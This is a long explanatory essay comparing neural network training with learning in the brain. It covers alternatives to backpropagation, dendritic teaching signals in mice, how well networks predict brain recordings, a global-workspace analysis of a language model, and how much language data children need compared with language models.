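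In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and special error units hold the difference between prediction and activity. During learning, the output is fixed at the correct answer, 2. The hidden unit then settles at about 1.59, between the 1 that the input implies and the 2.5 needed to produce the correct output. This leaves an error of 0.59 at the hidden unit and 0.73 at the output. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity coming in and the error at the unit it feeds. The errors are ordinary neural activity, and every update is local. But the standard version still uses w₂ for feedback, and settling takes time. Bartunov and colleagues suspect that any such process is too slow for a brain that has to act in real time.

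The hidden unit in this example moved towards its new value before any weight changed. In 2024 Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues called this "prospective configuration" and proposed it as a different principle of learning from backpropagation, not an approximation to it. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing. Backpropagation would weaken the connections from the sight of the river that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect less smell on its next visit. A network whose activity settles before its weights change can adjust other connections to protect the expectation of the smell. If this is right, the brain may benefit from not using backpropagation.

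Equilibrium propagation needs no error units at all. A network with two-way connections settles freely, and then settles again with its output nudged slightly towards the correct answer. Each weight changes according to how the product of the activities at its two ends differs between the two states:

change in weight ∝ (product after the nudge − product before it) ÷ size of the nudge

As the nudge shrinks towards zero, these changes approach the exact slopes. The rule turns errors into small differences in activity, which a brain could plausibly carry. But it still needs the two phases, as well as connections of equal strength in both directions.

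Theories based on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs, are attempts to explain learning without the two phases. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have some dendrites close to the cell body, where most sensory signals arrive, and others in a distant tuft near the surface of the brain, which receives feedback from other areas. If teaching signals arrive in the tuft, a neuron can receive them while still processing its normal input. This idea also specifies where experimenters could look for teaching signals, which most of the other proposals do not.

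### How well the alternatives learn

A rule that a brain could use is not much of an explanation if it can't learn difficult things. Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation on three sets of pictures. The rules did well on handwritten digits, and some came close to backpropagation on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The researchers then tried ImageNet, a much harder collection with 1,000 categories:

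| Method | Test images classified wrongly |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | 63.93% |
| Backpropagation, no shared weights | 71.43% |
| Feedback alignment, no shared weights | 93.08% |
| Best version of target propagation, no shared weights | 98.34% |

A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in the picture, which neurons have no known way of doing, so the fair comparison is among the last three rows. Random guessing would get 99.9% wrong, so the alternatives had barely learned.

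This was a serious failure, but it did not show that such rules can't scale. Bartunov and colleagues warned against that conclusion themselves, since researchers had spent years finding designs and settings that suit backpropagation. Four months later, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) reported much better results on ImageNet with sign symmetry. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, says that sign symmetry approaches backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet in some cases, and that improved forms of target propagation are increasingly comparable with backpropagation on image classification. The requirement for exact copies of the weights therefore looks much less important than it did in 1989.

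Rules that obey more of the biological constraints still do worse. In *Diffusing Blame*, Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) enforced Dale's principle by dividing each layer into excitatory and inhibitory streams. Their rule, error diffusion, assigns each hidden unit to one of the outputs and sends it that output's error. It classified 96.7% of handwritten digits correctly but only 61.7% of the small colour photographs. Direct feedback alignment, which ignores Dale's principle and sends the output errors straight to every layer through random weights, reached 97.6% and 69.1%. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that 62% is far from competitive with ordinary training. Error diffusion also depended on subtracting the average error over a batch of pictures. Without that step, its accuracy on the photographs fell to 13.8%. A brain sees one scene at a time, so it would need something like a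 running average instead.

Error diffusion did better at controlling simulated bodies by reinforcement learning. On the HalfCheetah task, it scored 5,494, against 3,520 for backpropagation. On Craftax, a more complicated exploration game, backpropagation scored 27.0 and error diffusion 20.9. Backpropagation is evidently not the best method for every task, although the HalfCheetah result comes from only five runs of each method.

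Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, surveyed the field and found that the largest systems demonstrated so far still rely on backpropagation or closely related methods. Training methods have stayed similar even as network designs have become very varied. Al Mubasher and Awad attribute this partly to hardware. The chips that train AI systems are built for large blocks of identical arithmetic, which suits backpropagation, and they handle scattered local updates badly. The absence of a large language model trained by a brain-like rule is therefore some evidence that these rules are weaker, but it also reflects the design of current chips.

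### Looking for error signals in the cortex

The brain has simpler teaching signals than those used in backpropagation. After a success, it can release dopamine to large groups of neurons, which strengthens recently active connections. Because every neuron in the group receives the same signal, it can't make one neuron fire more and its neighbour less when that is the correction needed. Backpropagation gives each unit its own signal. For decades nobody could test whether the cortex does this too, because nobody knew what any particular neuron ought to be doing.

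Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by deciding what the neurons should do. They chose eight or ten pyramidal neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex and divided them at random into two groups. A computer turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle when the first group was more active, and away from it when the second was. The mouse earned sugar water if the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds. Six mice learned the task over two weeks, largely by reducing the second group's activity.

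Meanwhile, the researchers recorded activity near each neuron's cell body and farther out along its main dendrite. The two usually rise together, so the team checked whether the dendrite's response was larger or smaller than the cell body's activity would predict. In all six mice, the dendritic response was relatively large in the first group when the error was shrinking and in the second group when the error was growing. A single message broadcast to all the cells would have affected both groups in the same way.

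The team also used light to switch on inhibitory cells that quieten the outer dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Mark Harnett, who led the team, calls it the first biological evidence of learning from neuron-specific signals in the cortex in the McGovern Institute's article *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*.

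The finding counts against the claim that the cortex has only broadcast signals, but it isn't evidence of full backpropagation. The weights that connected these neurons to the screen were in the researchers' computer, so no feedback fibre in the mouse could have copied them. The mouse's brain must have learned from experience which way each group turned the picture. Other neurons whose activity was correlated with one of the groups showed the same dendritic pattern as that group, so the brain may have been sending signals to sets of similar neurons rather than to each neuron separately. The signals also tracked changes in the error rather than its size, which is what standard backpropagation uses. Francioni and colleagues don't yet know whether the cortex passes errors from layer to layer, which is the main thing backpropagation does, and they say their results could also fit a form of target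 propagation.

It's also not certain that these were teaching signals, since they might have helped to control activity from moment to moment without changing any synapses. The light experiment doesn't settle this, because the inhibitory cells also made the neurons less active overall. The researchers recalibrated the task to the lower activity, so the mice didn't fail simply because the target was out of reach. But dendrites probably do more than one job, and shutting them down would disrupt all of those jobs.

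Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) studied a different area, the frontal cortex, in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata associated with action, correction, and learning*. They trained mice to lick one of two spouts, then moved both spouts to the right. A mouse that made its old movement towards the right spout now hit the left one, and such errors rose from 6% to 42% of the trials in which it should have gone right. Sometimes the mouse then corrected itself, and its tuft dendrites showed extra activity selectively in those cases. A pure error signal should have appeared whether or not the mouse corrected itself, so this activity seems to have more to do with the correction. Frontal and retrosplenial cortex may well use their dendrites differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that any activity following a mistake is a teaching signal.

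Error signals in dendrites are easier to find outside the cortex. *Cerebellar involvement in an evidence-accumulation decision-making task* reports recordings from Purkinje cells, the main output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. In 82% of them, the dendrites were more active after a wrong choice than after a reward, whether the animal had gone left or right. This activity seems to signal that a mistake has happened rather than give each cell its own correction. In the hippocampus, dendrites can hold information separately from the cell body. Infobae's *El hallazgo que cambia la forma de entender cómo las neuronas almacenan* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers moved a reward within a virtual environment that mice already knew. The cell bodies adapted immediately, but some dendrites kept their earlier patterns. The brain may have several learning rules, and the cortex may not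 use the same one as other regions.

### Does the difference matter?

The brain probably doesn't use the textbook backpropagation algorithm. People sometimes argue that networks trained by backpropagation therefore can't become generally intelligent. This follows only if general intelligence depends on something in the brain's learning rule that backpropagation can't supply, since two rules that arrived at the same weights would produce the same abilities.

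There is also a reason to expect the brain's rule to have something in common with backpropagation. For small changes to the weights, the change in the error is approximately

change in error ≈ Σ (slope for each weight × change in that weight)

A rule that reduces the error through small changes must therefore make this sum negative over time, so its changes must on the whole agree with the slopes that backpropagation calculates. It can do this indirectly, as feedback alignment does when it increases the error before reducing it. The argument doesn't cover large sudden changes, such as remembering something after seeing it once, or the growth of new connections. It also doesn't imply that all rules learn equally fast. If the brain's rule needs far fewer examples or does less damage to old knowledge, machines might be unable to match people in practice even though suitable weights exist. Any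 of these differences would be a better starting point for an argument against trained networks than the biology of feedback.

Discovering that the cortex approximates backpropagation would remove one possible obstacle to general intelligence in trained networks. It would not prove that they can achieve it, because the brain's intelligence may also depend on innate features that evolved.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986, spent much of his career looking for a version that a brain could use. As late as 2022 he proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on false data. In 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that backpropagation might be a better algorithm than the brain's. He said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 had hundreds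 of times more knowledge than any one person.

Taken at face value, this means that the model stored at least ten thousand times as much knowledge per connection as the brain. But the comparison is unfair. Much of the brain is used for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, while "knowledge" here mostly means facts that someone has written down. GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than any person could read. Someone who lives to eighty has about 2.5 billion seconds in which to train 100 trillion connections, or some 40,000 connections for every second of life. Hinton himself has suggested that brains are better at learning from little experience with a great many connections, and that backpropagation is better at storing a great deal of experience in relatively few.

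A cleaner test would give both algorithms the same network and the same training data. Bartunov and colleagues did this on ImageNet, and backpropagation easily outperformed its competitors. But those competitors were guesses about how the brain learns, and later versions have done better. Hinton's suggestion can't be properly tested until somebody finds the brain's actual learning rule, but it shows that the argument from biology could support either side. If the brain's way of learning is a compromise, made because its cells can't send precise errors backwards, a machine without that limitation may have an advantage.

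## Whether trained networks represent the world as brains do

A brain and a neural network could learn by different rules and still represent the world in similar ways. Neurons in the visual cortex respond in one pattern when a person sees a dog and in another when the person sees a car. A network that classifies photographs also has a distinct pattern of activity for each picture. Researchers call these patterns representations. They usually compare a brain's representations with a network's by testing how well one predicts the other.

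### How to score a network against a brain

Researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal, and record the activity of both. They don't know in advance which unit of the network, if any, corresponds to a particular neuron, so they look for a weighted sum of units that matches the neuron's responses. They choose the weights using some of the pictures or sentences and test them on the rest.

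Suppose a network has just two units, A and B, and 4A + 2B gives the best match to a neuron's firing rate on the first set of pictures. On four new pictures, the results are:

| New picture | Unit A | Unit B | Predicted rate (4A + 2B) | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Car | 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Chair | 2 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Face | 4 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

The squared errors add up to 16 + 16 + 64 + 0 = 96. Someone who ignored the pictures and always guessed the average rate, 12, would have squared errors totalling 160. So:

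score = 1 − 96/160 = 0.4

The network explains 40% of the variance in the neuron's responses. Even a perfect model wouldn't be expected to explain all of it, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same picture. If 20% of the variance is random across repeated showings, a perfect model would explain about 80%. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and the network has reached 40 ÷ 80 = 50% of it. With brain scans, researchers can also estimate the ceiling from how closely different people's responses agree, as in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025).

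### The monkey visual system

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, used this method on two macaques. They showed the monkeys 5,760 images of objects on cluttered backgrounds and used electrodes to record from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and 128 sites in V4, which provides most of IT's input.

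The researchers also ran thousands of small networks on the same images. Networks that were better at telling apart eight kinds of object, such as faces, boats and chairs, also tended to be better at predicting the responses of neurons in IT. The correlation was 0.55 among networks drawn at random and 0.78 among networks selected for accuracy.

They then searched for a larger network that could recognise objects as accurately as people. They selected it using other pictures, of entirely different kinds of object, and used the monkeys' data only to fit the final weighted sums. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4. The correct categories of the images alone predicted IT less well than the network did, so the network had captured more than the categories.

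The demands of its task seem to have led this network to a solution partly like the monkey's, even though nobody had designed it to imitate individual neurons. The task was not the only cause of the resemblance, because Yamins and colleagues considered only networks whose layered design was modelled on the visual pathway. About half of the explainable variance remained unexplained.

### What photographs cannot separate

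In "Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision", published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that a high score doesn't show that a network and a brain use the same features, because ordinary photographs mix many features. Suppose a neuron responds to the outline of a cat, and a unit in a network responds to the texture of fur. Photographs of cats nearly always contain both, so the unit's activity predicts the neuron's well. A picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin would separate the two features. People call such a picture a cat, but many networks trained on photographs classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues wanted experiments that change one feature at a time, and pointed to many findings in psychology that networks fail to reproduce.

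James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and other defenders replied that these failures are a reason to add more experiments to the tests and build better networks. They also wanted rival theories to be tested in the same way, which requires a model that can accept an image and make a prediction about it. This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but in making it they concede that the existing scores don't establish which features the brain uses.

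The scoring method can also make a poor model look good, because real networks have thousands of units and a weighted sum of that many is very flexible. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* measured this problem using people's judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. It fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million such judgements, generated artificial answers from one model at a time, and checked whether the method could identify which model had produced them. The method succeeded less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers. These were judgements, not brain recordings, but researchers fit brain recordings in much the same way, and there they have no guarantee that the right model is among the candidates.

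A vision network has passed a harder test by helping to explain the effects of brain damage. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, describe a long dispute over whether the medial temporal lobe, best known for its role in memory, also helps people tell complex objects apart. Some studies found that patients with damage there were worse at picking the odd one out, and others found no effect. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from those studies through a vision network, as a stand-in for the visual cortex. People could manage without the medial temporal lobe when the network's representations were enough to find the odd one out, but needed it when they weren't. This is better evidence of similarity than another high score on photographs, because nobody had fitted the network to the effects of brain damage.

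### Language models and simple features

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. According to the survey *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023), transformers (the design behind today's large language models) did better than older designs, and larger models better than smaller ones. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the brain recordings better. On one dataset the top model, GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights, reached 100% of the noise ceiling, the estimated limit that noise in the recordings sets on any model's score. Schrimpf's team took these results as evidence that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word. Even untrained transformers with random weights did well, which led some researchers to suggest that the design itself is brain-like.

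Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found much more mundane explanations. In the main dataset, people read short passages while a scanner recorded one image of brain activity after each sentence. Such scans measure blood oxygen, which changes slowly, so the scans for neighbouring sentences look alike whatever the sentences are about. Earlier studies had chosen their test sentences at random. If the third sentence of a passage was in the test set, the second and fourth were often in the training set, and a model could score well just because its own activity was similar for all three.

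To demonstrate this, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no information about language, only about which scans were neighbours. It outscored GPT2-XL. They then held out whole passages instead, and GPT2-XL explained only 3% to 4% of the variance, before any correction for noise. Much simpler features could account for most of that:

| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
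|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| The above, plus the meanings of individual words | 81% | 90% |
| The above, plus word senses in context and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Length and position alone accounted for 98% and 100% of what the untrained model explained, which left little or nothing for a brain-like design to explain. In a second dataset, recorded with electrodes from five people, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of what the trained GPT2-XL explained. In the third, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

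Length and position have no bearing on whether machines understand language as people do, but word meanings do. If a network has learned from text that "mouse" is more like "rat" than like "truck", and people's brains respond in a way that fits this, the network and the brain have something real in common, although it is far simpler than a shared way of understanding sentences. The reanalysis therefore weakens claims about next-word prediction and the transformer design more than it weakens the claim that brains and networks represent words in related ways.

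Hadidi, Feghhi, Song and colleagues extended the criticism to more models and methods in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. They found that position and the rate at which words arrive perform competitively with trained language models on these datasets. They acknowledged that many studies avoid the mistakes the paper describes.

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, who has published similar comparisons, expanded on that last point in his *Open reviews* (2025). He called the criticism of random splits "unequivocally correct", but after checking the literature, he thought that most published work holds out continuous stretches of data and that many studies since 2016 have controlled for word rate. He also thought the three datasets were small and odd. Other researchers have confirmed the link between a model's skill at predicting words and its brain score in much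 better data, including scans of 100 people and magnetic recordings of 95. Feghhi and colleagues had warned that simple features might do much worse on datasets with many hours of recording per person.

Newer studies support a middle position. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that the correlations hold up under new measures of similarity and are specific to models trained on human language, which the transformer design alone would not explain. It also reports that information about position is key to high scores. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predict brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the scores did not vary across layers as expected if prediction or compression of information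 were the main cause. It concludes that the likeness is robust but "less informative about shared computational mechanisms" than researchers had assumed.

### What happens as models improve

In vision, better networks had higher brain scores for a while, but this trend stopped, so the most capable networks are not necessarily the most brain-like. Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported in 2023 that as networks became more accurate at classifying photographs, they became worse at predicting activity in IT. In 2025 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf published a comparison of more than 600 vision models trained under controlled conditions. Larger models kept getting closer to human behaviour, but their match to neural recordings levelled off.

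Part of the trouble may be that the standard scores no longer distinguish between good models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tested a wide range of vision models on scans of people watching videos, and found that very different models looked equally brain-like. It then applied a stricter test. Each visual region of the brain resembles some other regions more than others, in a pattern that is very stable from person to person. A network layer that truly matches one region should resemble the other regions in the same pattern, but even top-ranked models often failed this test.

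Language models show a related split between brain scores and ability. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models of eight sizes through training. Brain scores tracked the models' grasp of grammar more closely than their knowledge of the world and ability to reason, which kept improving. The link between predicting words and predicting brain activity also faded once the models surpassed human proficiency. This makes sense if the recordings come from brain areas that handle language itself, since a model can get much better at chemistry without changing how it represents an ordinary sentence about a dog.

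*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) retrained language models so that their activity no longer predicted brain activity in people reading *Harry Potter*, and compared them with matched models that still predicted it. In six participants, this brain alignment dropped significantly while the model's ability to predict words did not change significantly. Yet the altered models did substantially worse on a collection of more than 200 language tasks. The retraining evidently removed something useful, which could have been a brain-like way of processing language or ordinary information about meaning that both the tasks and the brain predictions relied on. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) recommends experiments of this kind, in which researchers alter a network and see what changes, much as biologists do with laboratory animals.

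### Do all networks converge?

Networks with different designs often resemble both brains and one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and colleagues proposed an explanation, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that networks become more alike as they grow and learn from more data, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because they are all approximating the same reality. Networks are alike in this sense if the distances between their representations are similar. Two networks can represent a dog, a wolf and a truck with completely different numbers and still both place the dog closer to the wolf than to the truck.

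To measure this, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. For each pair, they found the picture's nearest neighbours in a vision network and the caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The score was the fraction of neighbours the two had in common, so two shared neighbours out of ten would score 0.2. In a collection of a thousand pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the best score was only about 0.16. The trend supports the hypothesis, but the networks are still far from sharing a single representation.

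There is also a theoretical reason to expect some convergence. Hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so two systems that both succeed at a hard task are more likely to have solved it in the same way. Carvalho and Lampinen attribute this "contravariance principle" to Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins. The results on vision don't fit a simple version of the principle well, since networks got better at a hard task while their solutions became less like the monkey's. Perhaps labelling photographs is the wrong hard task. A monkey also has to judge distances, grab branches and notice snakes, and a network can improve its labelling score by using visual details that don't help with any of these.

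Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, objects that networks can agree about observations without agreeing about causes. Suppose that half of all patients take a certain pill, and that 80% of those who take it recover, against 50% of those who don't. The pill might cause the difference, or it might do nothing and doctors might give it to patients who were more likely to recover anyway. The records would look the same in both cases. But if everyone took the pill, 80% would recover in the first case and 65%, the overall average, in the second. A network that learned only from the records could represent them perfectly without being able to tell which would happen. Thomas also suspects that networks converge because engineers train them in similar ways, not because they have found the structure of reality.

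The argument about causes is correct, and it rules out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that a good enough summary of observations would answer every question about the effects of intervening. It is less of an obstacle for actual AI systems, because language models learn from text that includes reports of clinical trials and explanations of how drugs work, and systems trained by reinforcement learning can intervene themselves.

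If the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right, it also means that a high brain score doesn't by itself show that a network works like a brain. Brains and networks learn about the same world, so any good model of that world should match brains to some extent, however it works inside.

### A workspace in a language model

In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which compares the organisation of thought instead of individual patterns of activity. It starts from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised systems working separately and without awareness. According to the theory, a few pieces of information at a time enter a shared "workspace" that all the systems can read, and people can then talk about this information, hold it in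 mind and reason with it. The researchers looked for a similar workspace in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They began with things the model could put into words. For each layer they calculated

J = average of (change in the final layer's activity ÷ small change in this layer's activity)

over a thousand sample texts and over all later positions in each text. From J they could work out which words a given pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. Averaging picks out a general readiness to say a word, as opposed to an effect that occurs in just one context. They named the set of such patterns the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that it accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer.

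These patterns relate to speech by construction, but they are also involved in reasoning. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space. In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The replacement changed deliberate reasoning but not an automatic skill, which is the division that workspace theory describes in people.

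The likeness is incomplete. In the brain, the activity caused by a faint sight or sound either fades or suddenly spreads and is sustained by loops between regions. A transformer processes each word in a single pass from the first layer to the last, without loops, although each word it writes becomes input for the next pass. However, later analyses found that the J-space settles quickly on one interpretation when evidence is ambiguous. The J-space can hold about 25 words at once, which seem to amount to about six separate ideas, while human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four items. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has the brain's full architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences.

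These results call for some caution because of who checked them. Anthropic studied its own model and invited outside experts to comment, as described in its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop workspace theory, so they have an interest in seeing it confirmed, and they suggested some of the experiments. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, not the whole study.

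Even so, this is a different kind of evidence from a brain score, because the researchers changed something inside the model and predicted what would go wrong. Training also produced the workspace without anyone building it in, presumably because a shared place for intermediate results is useful to a system that must combine them in many ways. If general intelligence needs a workspace, this removes one reason to doubt that training can supply one. But workspace theory is one of several theories of conscious thought, and nobody has shown that a workspace is enough for general intelligence.

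### From likeness to ability

Most of the evidence that trained networks acquire the representations human intelligence depends on comes from recognising objects and following ordinary sentences, which networks already do well. It therefore gives only limited support to the argument that networks will acquire human intelligence by acquiring those representations. Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, observe that the correspondence between language models and the brain's mechanisms for higher cognition is still poorly understood. They also observe that language and reasoning appear to be separable in the brain, which implies that a model could match the brain's language areas perfectly and still reason badly.

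A perfect score would not show that a network and a brain share a mechanism, even for the task tested. One program might multiply two numbers by repeated addition, and another by adding their logarithms. Their answers would predict each other perfectly, but the programs would differ in how long they take with large numbers and in what happens when a part fails. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues go further and deny that AI systems are theories of cognition at all.

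Similar representations are better evidence against the objection that trained networks can only pick up superficial regularities, unconnected to how a brain represents the world. The monkey experiments count against this objection for vision, and the shared structure of word meanings counts against it for language. But a network can become more capable without becoming more brain-like. Vision networks came to match or beat people at labelling photographs while their predictions of IT got worse, so a low brain score is poor evidence that a machine has reached its limit.

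## How much data brains and machines need

A twelve-year-old can talk about almost anything after hearing perhaps a hundred million words. Language models are trained on far more, and critics see the difference as a sign that machines learn the wrong way.

### Counting words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that a child is exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve, which it rounds up to 100 million. Other estimates are similar in size. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, or about 57 million in twelve years, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million for a college-age adult.

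Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 1.3 tokens per word, the rate that *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes, the child's 100 million words are 130 million tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The ratio is

33,000,000,000,000 ÷ 130,000,000 ≈ 250,000

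*Reading Without a Reader* gives a range of 50 to 200 million words for a child by age thirteen. V4-Pro was trained on about 130,000 to 500,000 times as many. A child who heard 7 million words a year would take about 3.6 million years to hear that much.

This comparison understates the machine's efficiency a little, because the machine also learned many languages and trained on a great many scientific papers. But a child wouldn't learn all that from another thousand years of listening, so it isn't obvious how to correct for the difference.

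### The scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss is the error from the "Paris" example (−ln of the probability the model gives to the correct token), averaged over a text. E is the loss even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can foresee every word of a text. N is the number of weights, and A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size. D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results.

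Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Their own model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula predicts

loss = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The exponent b determines how much more data a model needs to shrink the data term. Halving the term requires doubling D^0.28, which means multiplying D by 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. The data term is 0.18 at one trillion tokens, 0.09 at 12 trillion, and 0.045 at about 140 trillion.

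One explanation for this slow improvement is that a model learns many separate things, most of them rare. The word "the" occurs in nearly every sentence, but "ibex" might not occur in a whole shelf of books. If a network needs a certain number of examples to learn each item, it soon learns the common ones, but it needs more and more text to get enough examples of the rarer ones. Learning a rarer item also reduces the average loss by less, because the item seldom comes up.

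In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a graph in Hoffmann's paper and found that the published formula fitted the data badly. Their fit gives b = 0.366, so halving the data term takes between six and seven times as much data, rather than the twelve times the original formula implied. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training a model on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training it on new text, though further repetition helps less and less.

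In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how well a model could do with little text and unlimited computing power. They trained several large networks on the same text many times, strongly discouraged large weights, and combined the networks. With 200 million tokens, which is close to the amount of language a child receives, they got the same loss as their standard method would get with about five times as many. The exponents therefore describe how people currently train networks, at a time when text has been cheaper than computation, and are not a limit on all networks.

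The formula is also about predicting text, which people are bad at. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were worse at guessing the next token than even a fairly small version of GPT-3. So some of the 33 trillion tokens go toward learning a skill that no child acquires.

### Why the gap might matter

The argument against current methods goes roughly like this:

1. A child learns a language, and a good deal about the world, from about 100 million words.
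2. Networks need thousands of times as much text to do as well.
3. A learner that needs so many examples must be picking up particular cases and shallow patterns, where a child finds general principles.
4. General intelligence requires coping with situations for which there are few examples.
5. So networks trained in this way will not become generally intelligent, however much data they get.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, since a learner could be slow for other reasons. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, provides some of the best evidence that children and networks really do learn differently. He used parents' reports of the words spoken by 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

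(age)^κ

The exponent κ sets how fast a child's odds of saying a word grow with the total speech she has heard. If κ is 1, each month of listening adds the same amount to the odds at any age. Frank's estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a child of 20 months has even odds of saying "spoon", and by 22 months she has heard 10% more speech. If κ were 1, her odds would rise to 1.1 to 1, a probability of 52%. If κ is 11, they rise to 1.1^11, or about 2.9 to 1, a probability of 74%.

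Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of recorded conversation with children, and their κ was about 1. Learning under the scaling law doesn't accelerate either, since every doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the remaining data term (18% if b is 0.28). Children, by contrast, get better at learning as they learn. Frank suggests that their brains mature and process speech faster, and that they use the words they know to work out new ones. He had only reports of what children said aloud, so part of the acceleration could come from better control of the tongue, though this seems unlikely to explain all of it.

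### What evolution had already learned

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that the usual comparison between the data children and machines need leaves out most of the child's training. A foal stands within hours of birth, and a spider spins a web without being taught. Evolution selected brains that could do these things or learn them quickly. Zador thinks training a network from random weights corresponds to evolution as much as to childhood.

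But evolution had to pass its results on through the genome, which is small. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits and the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A list of the brain's connections would need about 37 bits to name the target of each one, since 2^37 is enough to number all 86 billion neurons. For a hundred trillion synapses:

100 trillion × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 bits

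The genome is about 600,000 times too small to hold this list, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a plan of the finished one, and he suggests that the bottleneck favours rules that work in many situations. In 2024 he and colleagues applied a similar bottleneck to artificial networks, compressing the trained weights by several orders of magnitude. Networks rebuilt from the compressed form could approach the original's performance without further training.

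Evolution can explain some of the child's advantage, but it can't have supplied anything like the contents of 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek says V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which even at four bits each take up about a thousand times as much space as the human genome. Whatever children inherit has to be compact, such as a good way of learning or a tendency to attend to faces and voices.

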